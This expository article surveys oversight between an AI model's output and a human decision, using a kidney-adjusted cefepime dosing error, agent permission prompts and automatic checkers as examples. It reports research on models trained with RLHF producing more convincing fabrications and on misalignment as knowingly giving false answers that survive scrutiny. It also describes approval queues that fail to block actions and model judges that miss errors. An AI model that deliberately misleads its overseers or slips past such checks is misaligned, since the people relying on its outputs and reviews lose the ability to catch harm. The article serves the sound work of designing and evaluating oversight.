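# Oversight between an AI model's output and a human decision

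## What lies between a model's output and a person's decision

When a person uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to help with a decision, some time usually passes between the model's output and the person's action. The output may be an answer, a recommendation, a document or a proposed action. Before the person acts, software can check the output, a colleague can review it, and an organisation's rules can determine who has to approve it. "Pre-decision oversight" is a descriptive label for all such checks, aids and rules, since the literature has no settled name for this stage. It differs from training, which changes the model itself, and from monitoring, which tracks a deployed system's behaviour to detect problems and respond to them.

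### A dosing question

Suppose a physician is treating a 70-year-old woman for pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. She weighs 60 kg, and her kidneys are weak but stable, with a serum creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL (creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood). The physician wants to give her cefepime, an intravenous antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, and asks a language model for the dose. The model's answer is 2 g every 8 hours.

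For a patient with healthy kidneys that would be right. Baxter Healthcare's *Cefepime Injection* (2025), the prescribing label for one version of the drug, includes a formula for estimating creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys work. With this patient's numbers, and the label's correction factor of 0.85 for women, it gives:

0.85 × 60 × (140 − 70) / (72 × 2.0) ≈ 25 mL/min

For a clearance between 11 and 29, the label's table reduces 2 g every 8 hours to 2 g every 24 hours, so the model's answer would give the patient 6 g a day instead of 2 g. The first dose is the same on both schedules, so the error matters only from the second dose on, but it can then be serious. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2012), searched its adverse-event reports from 1996 to early 2012 and found 59 patients who had a prolonged, non-convulsive seizure while on cefepime. In 56 of these cases, the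 prescriber had not properly adjusted the dose for weak kidneys.

Five things can still happen to the model's answer before the physician signs the order. Software with access to the patient's record can withhold the answer, so the physician never sees the dose of 2 g every 8 hours. Or the software can correct the dose to 2 g every 24 hours. Correcting an answer requires more than withholding it, because the software has to supply the right dose, not just establish that the model's dose is probably wrong.

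The software can also leave the answer unchanged and add information, such as the estimated clearance and the matching row of the label's table. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* (Sonoda, 2025) describes a paper-based version at Sonoda's own hospital, which printed each patient's kidney function on the prescription, marked the drugs that the kidneys excrete, and produced a sheet of correct doses for four of them. Dosing errors for the four drugs fell from 26 percent to 3 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and pharmacists there also queried excessive doses with the prescriber, so the printed information was not solely responsible for the drop.

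Another possibility is to send the answer to someone else. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* proposes a queue in which pharmacists accept, modify or dismiss a model's suggestions about cancer drugs. For severe side effects, and for drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose, a pharmacist would have to confirm any change to an order before it was made.

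Finally, the physician can delay the rest of the order. The first 2 g is correct on either schedule, so the patient can have it at once, and even on the model's schedule the next dose isn't due for eight hours. Delay only helps if somebody uses the time to check the model's answer.

### Who does the checking

The case involves four roles. The model produces the answer. The hospital's dosing software is an automatic checker. The physician is the decision maker, the person who acts on the output or declines to. A pharmacist reviewing the order is a separate reviewer. Hospitals already work this way for ordinary prescriptions. Sonoda counts two checkpoints before a drug reaches the patient, the physician's order and the pharmacist's audit. A language model can also serve as the checker. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover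 study by Ong and colleagues in which model screening combined with physician review caught more medication errors than either did alone.

One person can hold two of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also overrides its errors. In the dosing case, a physician on a night shift with no pharmacist on duty is both the decision maker and the only reviewer. The order then gets no independent human review, although it formally counts as reviewed by a person.

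Oversight also depends on what happens if a reviewer does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a required approval a gate, because the process cannot continue without it, and a veto power a switch, because the process continues unless someone steps in. The physician's signature is a gate, even if the physician signs without reading. The pharmacist's review is a gate if the pharmacy will not release the drug without it, and a switch if the pharmacist can only phone to object. Baum and Laux's test is whether the reviewer can intervene before the output takes effect, so a slow review at the end of the day still qualifies as long as the orders wait for it.

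### Mistaken answers and misleading ones

Oversight at this stage has to cope with two problems, and the simpler one is that the model may be wrong. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions very close to the one above. Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave three patient vignettes to the free versions of six AI tools and asked for doses of cefepime or a related antibiotic in patients with failing kidneys. They compared the answers with the team's consensus, which was based on the literature. Agreement averaged 63 percent, ranging from 28 percent for Google Gemini to 94 percent for OpenEvidence, a tool that its makers trained on medical literature. The same tool often gave a different dose when asked the same question again, and in the most extreme case the highest daily dose was eleven times the lowest. These results show that the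 error in the dosing case is realistic, although three vignettes and free tools from 2025 cannot establish how often today's models get doses wrong.

The harder problem is an output that misleads the person who must judge it. In the same experiment, a model asked about a 10 kg toddler correctly calculated the child's drug clearance with standard equations. It then recommended at most half the daily dose that the investigators considered right and overstated the hourly rate tenfold. A hurried reader would see competent pharmacology. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that this look of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer. Their figures give some support to the worry that surface features are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. ChatGPT used standard equations in 15 of 18 responses and agreed with the literature half the time, while OpenEvidence never used them and agreed most often.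 Claude acknowledged uncertainty in every response, which is honest but does not help a physician pick out the wrong answers.

Training can make outputs more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that human raters approve. Both versions fabricated evidence for their answers, but raters found the trained version's fabrications more convincing, its arguments more consistent and its fallacies harder to spot. Models also picked out fragments of the reference text that seemed to support a wrong answer, which caused trouble even for raters who checked the text. These observations come from particular examples and older models, but any training that rewards approval strengthens whatever wins approval, whether or not the answer is right.

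*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a related distinction between mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, and misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. An example of misalignment is giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system knows them to be false. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include biases absorbed in training. The person receiving an answer hardly needs to settle whether it is a mistake or misalignment, because convincing but faulty equations mislead the physician in either case.

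The choice of check, though, depends on whether an output is mistaken or misleading. Repeating the calculation tends to reveal a plain mistake. In a misleading output, the citations and worked steps that a reviewer would use are themselves unreliable, so the reviewer has to check against something outside the output. That is easy in the dosing case, because the laboratory result and the label's table exist independently of the model, but many questions that people ask models have no such independent source.

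### Measuring checks and reliance

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Suppose a hospital uses its dosing software to check 100 of the model's answers, 30 of which are wrong. The software flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 correct ones, so its catch rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is 20 percent.

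Overseers who catch more faulty outputs also tend to flag more correct ones. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting faulty outputs as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. A hospital that wants to miss fewer errors can act on less evidence. For example, it could flag every cefepime answer above 2 g a day when the patient's clearance is 60 or lower. That rule catches the 6 g in the dosing case, but it also flags 4 g a day for a patient with a clearance of 45, even though that dose is correct on the label for the same infection.

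A flag also becomes less reliable as the model improves, even if the check stays the same. If only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, software with the same two rates catches 4 errors and raises 19 false alarms, so more than four flags in five are false.

Some errors are missed for a different reason, which changing the threshold will not fix. Hambrick and colleagues' vignettes include a 25-year-old woman whose creatinine had doubled to 3.0 mg/dL in a day and who had passed no urine for 24 hours. The label's formula puts her clearance at about 27 mL/min, but her true clearance must be close to zero. The formula assumes a steady creatinine level, as Baxter Healthcare notes on the label, so software that applies it mechanically would approve a dose meant for much healthier kidneys than hers.

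Over-reliance and under-reliance describe the person, not the check. Over-reliance means following a wrong output when one's own judgment would have been better. The physician over-relies if they would have ordered 2 g every 24 hours unaided but sign for every 8 hours because the model's answer looked authoritative. If the physician would have ordered every 8 hours anyway, the patient is no better off, but this is a shared error, not over-reliance. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what the physician would have done without the model.

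Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output that would have helped. Had the model's answer been 2 g every 24 hours, a distrustful physician might still have signed for the higher dose. Rejecting a correct recommendation to give more also does harm, since too little antibiotic can fail to control the infection. Older, rule-based alerts show how common under-reliance can be. Sonoda reports a study by Cho and colleagues in which prescribers ignored 78 percent of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Of 289 ignored alerts that were examined more closely, 204 had been wrongly ignored. Vague alerts and frequent false alarms seem to contribute by wearing down people's attention.

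A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that prescribers rely on a system appropriately, either. In another study in Sonoda's review, a system filled in the dose, frequency and duration according to the patient's kidney function, and prescribers accepted 96 percent of 44,267 such orders. That rate would be alarming if many of the orders were wrong, and it can't be used alone to determine whether they were right.

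All of these terms assume that someone can say which answer is correct. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where that assumption fails. In May 2026 the investigators asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find missing drugs in the treatment of 100 invented kidney patients. For two classes of drug the prompt stated detailed criteria, and the models found 97 to 100 percent of the omissions, which mostly reflects an ability to follow instructions. The investigators then tested whether the models would start a third class in patients with almost no kidney function, for whom the guideline they used makes no recommendation either way. Agreement with the investigators' own rule ranged from 85 percent for one model to 10 percent for two others, and every model that withheld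 the drug gave an explicit reason. Yeh and colleagues decline to call these disagreements errors. A catch rate has no clear meaning in such cases, and a physician still has to decide whether to start the drug.

### Origins

People were supervising automated machinery long before language models existed. Gaube and colleagues trace human oversight through decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, which found, among other things, that people are bad at staying alert when they watch passively for long periods. The same field produced a scale of levels of automation, which Baum and Laux quote. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. Decision-support systems then brought checks into professional work. In a hospital trial by Chertow and colleagues that Sonoda reviews, software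 showed prescribers a suitable dose and interval as they entered an order, and 67 percent of doses were appropriate with the system, compared with 54 percent without it. Such software applies fixed rules to a known list of drugs, whereas a language model can produce an answer on almost anything, often in a field for which nobody has written the rules.

Scalable oversight, a separate line of work, began with the training of AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. From 2018 on, researchers proposed using AI to help people judge AI, for example through debate, in which two models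 argue for opposing answers before a judge. The same aids could also help a person decide what to do with an output. However, *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Neither tradition has a name for this stage. "Scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight", the term Shah and colleagues prefer, refer mainly to better supervision for training. "Human oversight", as Gaube and colleagues define it, also covers retraining a system weeks after the event. "Human-in-the-loop" is even looser. Baum and Laux point out that people use it both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

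## How it differs from training and from monitoring

Suppose the model in the dosing case gets cefepime doses wrong for many patients with weak kidneys. Training acts on the model. The developer can train it on more examples of such patients, which changes every answer it gives afterwards. Pre-decision oversight acts on one output at a time. The hospital can have a pharmacist check each answer before a physician signs, which leaves the model as it was. Monitoring acts on a running system or on patterns across many outputs. The hospital can review a month of answers, notice that the mistakes cluster in patients with low clearance, and stop using the model for them. Most of the other differences between the three methods follow from what each acts on.

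| | Training | Pre-decision oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the output exists | After the output exists and before the decision maker acts on it | While the system runs, usually after people have acted on the outputs |
| Information available | Many past examples, but nothing about the case at hand | This output and the facts of this case | Many outputs, and sometimes their consequences |
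| What people can still undo | The developer can retrain the model or return to an earlier version, but cannot recall old answers | The decision maker can still drop or change the output, because nothing has happened yet | Some consequences, such as a bank transfer, but not a dose that a patient has received |
| Who can apply it | Mainly the developer; a user organisation needs access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service | The user organisation, and the developer for checks that it builds into the product | Both: the developer sees use across customers, the user organisation sees what happened in its own cases |
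| Feedback into the model | Yes, that is the purpose | None, unless someone later trains on the records | Only if someone retrains the model on the findings |

None of the three can replace the others because each relies on different information. A developer who trains a model on data from thousands of kidney patients doesn't know this 70-year-old woman's creatinine. The pharmacist knows it but sees only one wrong dose, and can't tell whether the model often makes this mistake. The monthly review can show that, but by then other patients have had the drug. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for people who review only a system's overall performance. They can cover many decisions but see harm to individuals late.

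A reviewer's ability to catch errors before a decision also depends on what the screen shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Users cannot catch an error in the details of one step if they approve only the agent's overall plan, but an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

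A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, fits none of the three categories. Like training, it affects all later outputs, but it does not change the model, and a hospital can write one in an afternoon. Baum and Laux cover such measures under "anticipatory" involvement, which includes rules that someone writes in advance and revises with experience. They point out that a hospital's own cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system happens when, for the developer, the system is already running. The hospital's rule about which cefepime answers to flag is also anticipatory, because the hospital writes it before any output. Applying the rule to a particular answer is pre-decision oversight.

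### Three accounts of oversight

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed at a 2025 research seminar separates the task, meaning the AI system, its users and the organisation around them, from the people who oversee it. Overseers monitor and intervene. To monitor well, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose but has no power to hold the order can monitor the system but not intervene.

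The framework then divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. One of its examples is a system that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 percent from their recorded interviews. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager can disregard one applicant's score, for instance because the recording is poor. In the systemic layer, a technician watches how the scores of different groups change over time and can stop the system. In the compliance layer, officers decide whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness.

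A known weakness in the scoring system shows why an organisation might want more than one layer of oversight. Poor audio causes transcription errors that can lower an applicant's score, and these errors are worse when the applicant's first language is not English. The manager may notice a bad recording, but only a comparison across many applicants can show that one group is disadvantaged. Only the real-time layer overlaps with pre-decision oversight. The other two are mostly monitoring, and they lead to training when the overseers fix a problem by retraining the system.

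Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They list three ways to do this, in order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy requires people to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone. At its highest level, called complementarity, the person and system together do better than either would alone. A pharmacist who queries every cefepime order would do well at error detection but badly at synergy, because they would also query the correct orders.

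The paper that introduced the framework applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise helped find unclear responsibilities. In hiring, for example, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The exercise did not measure whether organisations that use the framework catch more errors.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the field differently, into control and oversight. Control aims to prevent failures before or during a system's use, through technical measures and day-to-day management. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one. On these definitions, most pre-decision oversight is control. A dose limit in the hospital's software is a technical control, and a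 physician's approval of each order is a human control. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and system prompts are also controls, because both restrict what the model produces. Control therefore includes both training and checks on single outputs, though a hospital can usually apply only the checks.

The distinction is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in, and this seems to be control by their own definition. They answer in part that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. They also acknowledge that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, when a human inspector works at the end of an automated production line, the inspection is oversight if the line and the inspector are treated as separate systems, but control if they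 are treated as one. The inspector does the same work either way, though the choice can affect how the organisation manages and documents it.

Manheim and Homewood argue that human supervision can work only if harm develops slowly enough for a person to understand the situation and react, which rules out human review of something like a car's fuel injection. The person must also be able to recognise a failure. They therefore doubt the value of real-time review when a language model changes the code of a complex system, since even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Tests may help in such cases.

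They also suggest measuring a safeguard by multiplying its coverage, detection rate and remediation rate. Suppose the hospital runs its dosing software on only half of the model's answers, the software catches 80 percent of the errors in those answers, as in the earlier example, and physicians correct nine out of ten of the errors it flags. The safeguard then removes 36 percent of all errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36), far fewer than the catch rate alone would suggest.

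Baum and Laux use their distinction between a gate and a switch to define two common terms. A person is "in the loop" when acting as a gate, like the physician who has to sign, and "on the loop" when acting as a switch, like a pharmacist who can only veto an order.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is prepared to monitor the system consciously and able to intervene, so that the risks fall substantially. By this definition, routine approval is not oversight. A physician who signs every order without reading it is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. An attentive pharmacist who lets a correct order pass doesn't change that order either, but would have stopped a wrong one. A record of approved orders would not distinguish the two.

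This affects how one reads European law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may offer more protection than someone who merely signs each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but adds that this becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions, so the two works differ less than their rankings suggest.

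One person can also be both in the loop and on the loop, like the physician on a night shift without a pharmacist. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. They propose that an independent person at another level of the organisation review the physician's decisions, or that the software flag where the physician's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

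Independence also has a mental side, which Baum and Laux assess by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A physician who works out the clearance from the laboratory result could have. Their contrasting example is an intensive care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. Even when this clinician overrides an alert, their judgment still draws on the system it should be correcting.

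*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts from the theory of computation to subdivide human involvement further. It distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and extensive interaction between person and system. A physician who only signs is performing a single action, while one who questions the model, corrects its assumptions and asks again is interacting extensively. The paper concludes that the safety and legal status of these arrangements vary greatly, which is a good reason not to treat everyone "in the loop" alike.

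### Where the accounts disagree

The papers disagree most sharply over whether approving an AI suggestion counts as oversight. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues count each decision to accept or override a suggestion as oversight. For Baum and Laux, if the process requires a controller's acceptance, the controller is part of that process and does not become an overseer by accepting. Baum and Laux also co-authored the framework that Gaube and colleagues present, but separate teams wrote its examples and the group chose not to make them uniform. Both papers also accept that one person can hold two roles. The difference still matters in practice, because a hospital that counts signatures would report a great deal of oversight under the first view and perhaps none under the second.

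The accounts also use different names for the correction of a single output in real time. Gaube and colleagues call it oversight, while Manheim and Homewood treat it mainly as control. Manheim and Homewood also count software that blocks a dose with no person present as a control. The other two accounts are about people, and they include such software only as an aid to an overseer or as a limit that somebody set in advance.

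"Pre-decision oversight" is a less demanding label than any of these. It covers checks by software as well as by people, and it describes when a check happens, not whether it works. A routine signature therefore counts as pre-decision oversight, though a poor example of it. Baum and Laux's stricter usage is a useful warning that an organisation can put a check in the right place and still gain nothing from it.

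### Six hard cases

To classify a doubtful case, one can ask whether the step changes the model or only handles one output, and whether it happens before the decision maker acts. These two questions settle four of the six cases below. The other two, a filter that stops an answer midway and a program that picks the best of several answers, remain partly borderline because it is unclear when the output begins to exist.

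Critiques are fairly easy to classify by how they are used. Suppose a second model comments that the cefepime answer ignores the patient's clearance. If a developer converts this critique into a low score and trains the first model on it, the critique serves as a reward label, and using it is part of training. If the hospital later shows the same text to a physician who is about to sign, it is advice about one output, and therefore pre-decision oversight. The use also determines how much damage a mistaken critique can do. Mistaken advice may lead one physician to reject a correct dose, while training on the same critique and others like it can shift the model's answers for all later patients.

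Approvals can also serve as both oversight and training. Gaube and colleagues describe developers who analyse which recommendations air traffic controllers accepted or rejected, and who retrain the models accordingly. The controller's choice to accept or reject a recommendation is pre-decision oversight, and the later use of the log is training. Some systems could update after every click, so that a single click served both purposes. The two would still be separable, because the developer could switch off the updates without affecting the controller's decision.

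Flagging a conversation the next day is normally monitoring. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The course updated the assistant from their comments only once. Their reviews could improve later answers but not those that students had already read, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

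A warning is pre-decision oversight if it comes before the physician acts, however late it is. In the original dosing case, the physician has already signed, so a flag 23 hours after the first dose is monitoring. By then the patient has had three doses instead of one, although the flag can still prevent the remaining doses.

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask for permission before they act. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this approval from two other common arrangements. In one, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. In the other, the agent works alone until it meets a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation. A permission prompt is pre-decision oversight of the action it describes. Inspection afterwards can also qualify. If the agent edits a copy of the code and a person decides whether to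 adopt it, the edited copy is the output and adopting it is the decision.

A permission prompt counts as a check only if a refusal stops the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing this by tracing a proposed action through to its effects, deliberately causing failures along the way, and checking that a rejection blocks every path. The author's own approval queue failed the test because the software stopped enforcing approvals when a program it needed was missing. A prompt also covers only what it shows, so approving a plan does not check each command. The check works less well if people don't read the prompts, and Baum and Laux would not call an automatic click oversight, but the click still comes after the model's output and before the action.

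Many chat products display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a filter that detects an unsafe dose being written might cut the answer off after "cefepime 2 g every". This filter is harder to classify, because pre-decision oversight begins when an output exists, and here only part of one does. It seems reasonable to treat the displayed part as the output, which makes the filter a form of pre-decision oversight as long as a physician still has to sign. It isn't training, because the model stays the same, and it isn't monitoring, because the physician has not acted. If an agent instead executes each command as soon as the model generates it, some commands may already have taken effect by the time the filter stops the output, and the filter can't prevent those.

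Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and they may filter out an unacceptable reply at that stage. Manheim and Homewood treat this as control within a single system, though they concede that the classification is arguable. Since the user has not yet received anything, such filtering is better understood as part of producing the output. A separate filter between the model and the screen could be classified either way, depending on whether it counts as part of the product.

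The same difficulty arises when a program samples eight answers to the dosing question, scores them and shows the physician only the best one. If the developer builds this selection into its product, the hospital receives one answer, and the selection is part of generating it. But if the hospital requests eight answers and scores them itself, it is checking eight outputs before use.

It also matters whether the program can reject all eight answers, because one that always displays its top-ranked answer will display a wrong dose whenever all eight are wrong. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a selector with a minimum standard, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. The selector simulates many possible futures for each candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions). It excludes a policy if the estimated probability of violating a constraint is above a limit ε, or if the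 average loss in the worst outcomes is above a limit κ. It compares the remaining policies by expected benefit, and it can escalate a decision when the risk is too high. The proposal is a single author's design, and its results depend on whether the simulated futures resemble real ones, but it shows how selection can act as a gate. Choosing among several answers is closest to pre-decision oversight when the user organisation runs the selection and the program can withhold every answer.

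## Automatic checks that block, correct or withhold an output

An automatic check tests an output before anybody uses it, by applying a fixed rule, looking for evidence in documents, or using a second model to assess it. Fixed rules give the most certain results but cover the fewest questions. A second model can assess almost anything, but its results are the least certain.

### Fixed rules

Suppose the model in the dosing case supports its answer with a quotation from the cefepime label and a calculation of the patient's clearance. A program can search the label for the quotation and redo the calculation. If the words are not in the label, the model has misquoted it, and if the recomputed clearance differs, the model's arithmetic is wrong. For computer code, a program can run tests that specify what the code should return for particular inputs. A failed test usually means the code has a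 fault, though sometimes the test is wrong.

An output can pass an automatic check and still be wrong. In a recommended drug dose, for example, the quotation from the dosing table may be genuine but come from the row for patients with healthy kidneys when the patient's kidneys are impaired. The arithmetic may be correct but use last month's creatinine instead of a current result. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested.

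Rules can also reject good outputs if they test a convention instead of what matters. Wahi (2026) describes such a rule in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on software that reviews contracts and code. The rule compared the contract passage a model had picked out with the passage a human reviewer had picked out. It divided the number of words the two passages shared by the number of words in the two combined, and required a result of at least 0.5. Models that quoted only the operative sentence, or shortened a long one with an ellipsis, failed even when human readers considered them right.

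### Checking an agent's commands and edits

When the output is an action, a check has to run before the action takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checking a complete plan before any of it runs from checking each action just before it runs. Checking the plan can prevent every harmful step, but only if the agent has written the whole plan in advance. Checking each action works for plans that change during execution, but it can't detect a problem in a step the agent hasn't generated yet.

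*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the action-by-action approach on shell commands, the typed instructions that tell a computer to run a program. The main concern was silent failure, in which an action has the wrong effect but produces no error message. The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of the commands, 1,986 were valid and came from a collection that people maintain. The other 7,944 were altered versions, divided equally among four faults: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. An option is a setting such as "-r".

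The checker asks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists, and whether each option appears in the program's help text. The results depend on how many of these checks are active:

| Checks in use | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists and syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
| Both, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Both, plus options except an ambiguous type | 95.8% | 7.0% |

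All 198 false alarms in the third row involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Althoubi therefore recommends that the syntax and program checks block a command but that a doubtful option only trigger a warning. The check takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the software has read the help text.

The catch rates probably overstate how well the checker works. It uses the same shell parser and program lookup that confirmed the errors in the test set, so it was guaranteed to catch every error of those two kinds. Skipping the ambiguous options didn't lower the rates because none of the invented errors was of that type. Althoubi also tried the checker on 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, but all were valid, so they can't show how many real mistakes it would catch.

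The second half of the study covers edits to code. An agent can specify where an edit belongs by giving line numbers or by quoting the code it replaces. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, then changed the files slightly before applying the edits, just as a file can change after an agent reads it but before the agent edits it. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that required an exact match with the quoted code were never applied in the wrong place, but only 17.6 percent of them still worked.

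Althoubi's own program accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and beats the next-best match by at least 0.20. Otherwise it rejects the edit. It put one edit in the wrong place in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 percent of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98 percent for looser matching. The stricter rule is often better anyway, because an agent can retry a rejected edit but may never notice that an edit has corrupted a file.

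These checks test only whether the computer can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is a good idea. A valid command that deletes the wrong folder would pass, and so would an edit that puts faulty logic in the right place.

### Comparing claims with sources

A source-based check searches for passages relevant to each claim in an output and decides whether they support it. It can show that a claim agrees with a document, but not that the document is right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a check using only the sources cited in an AI-written research report skips claims without a citation and accepts claims whose source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

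Their own checker searches the wider literature, generates follow-up questions about each document it finds, and repeats the search until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. Its accuracy on their benchmark was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of SAFE, an older checker that relies on short search excerpts. Such a checker's accuracy is hard to measure because people also struggle with the task. When the researchers tested PhD-level specialists on claims with known answers in their own fields, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent correctly.

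A source-based check can fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misjudges the evidence it finds. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these two causes using 293 claims and a small open model. They first searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve the results.

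When Pavlíček and colleagues searched the full collections instead, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More searching did not recover the loss. A more capable model doesn't remove the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims with different evidence. Its accuracy was 81.0 percent with no evidence, 87.3 percent with the right evidence, and 38.1 percent with passages from a simple keyword search. On 55 claims about climate, the differences were much smaller (69.1, 70.9 and 60.0 percent), so the size of the effect depends heavily on the claims. Still, an organisation that adds a poor search to a good model may get a worse checker than the model alone.

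### A second model as judge

A model judge can assess qualities that no fixed rule covers, such as whether an explanation follows from its premises. Its verdict is an estimate, and its value depends on how often the judge has been right on similar outputs. The judge also can't detect a conflict with information it hasn't received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked a model what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that received only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it identified one that gave a price range.

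Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, measured how much it helps to give an AI judge the source document, using 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. They scored the judges on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document also reduced the false alarm rate from 43 to 15 percent. At those scores, a 15 percent false alarm rate means that the judges caught 70 to 74 percent of the unsupported claims. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, made very little difference.

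Giving the judge a correct answer instead of the source works when only one answer is acceptable. News summaries can be acceptable in many forms, and Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary to the article raised the false alarm rate from 31 to 70 percent. The judge seems to have treated sentences as errors because they weren't in the reference summary. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 624 answers to open-ended questions. Judging them against reference answers produced 66 overly strict judgments and only 5 overly lenient ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

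A judge's mistakes do more damage when software uses its report to correct the output. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models revised their responses after a judge's report, and a program counted how many of the user's instructions each response satisfied. When the judge had not seen the instructions, the share of instructions satisfied fell from 84 to 70 percent. Telling the models to revise without a report raised it to 87 percent, and giving them an accurate list of the failed instructions raised it to 90 percent. A hospital that wants its software to rewrite doses therefore needs more evidence about the checker than one that only wants a warning.

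In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported statements in news summaries, with the article available. Both models agreed with the original human labels on 86 to 89 percent of summaries. In the larger of the two datasets, only 18.4 percent of summaries contained an error, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the labels almost 82 percent of the time. The smaller dataset is more informative because about half of its summaries had errors, and the models still reached 86 and 88 percent agreement.

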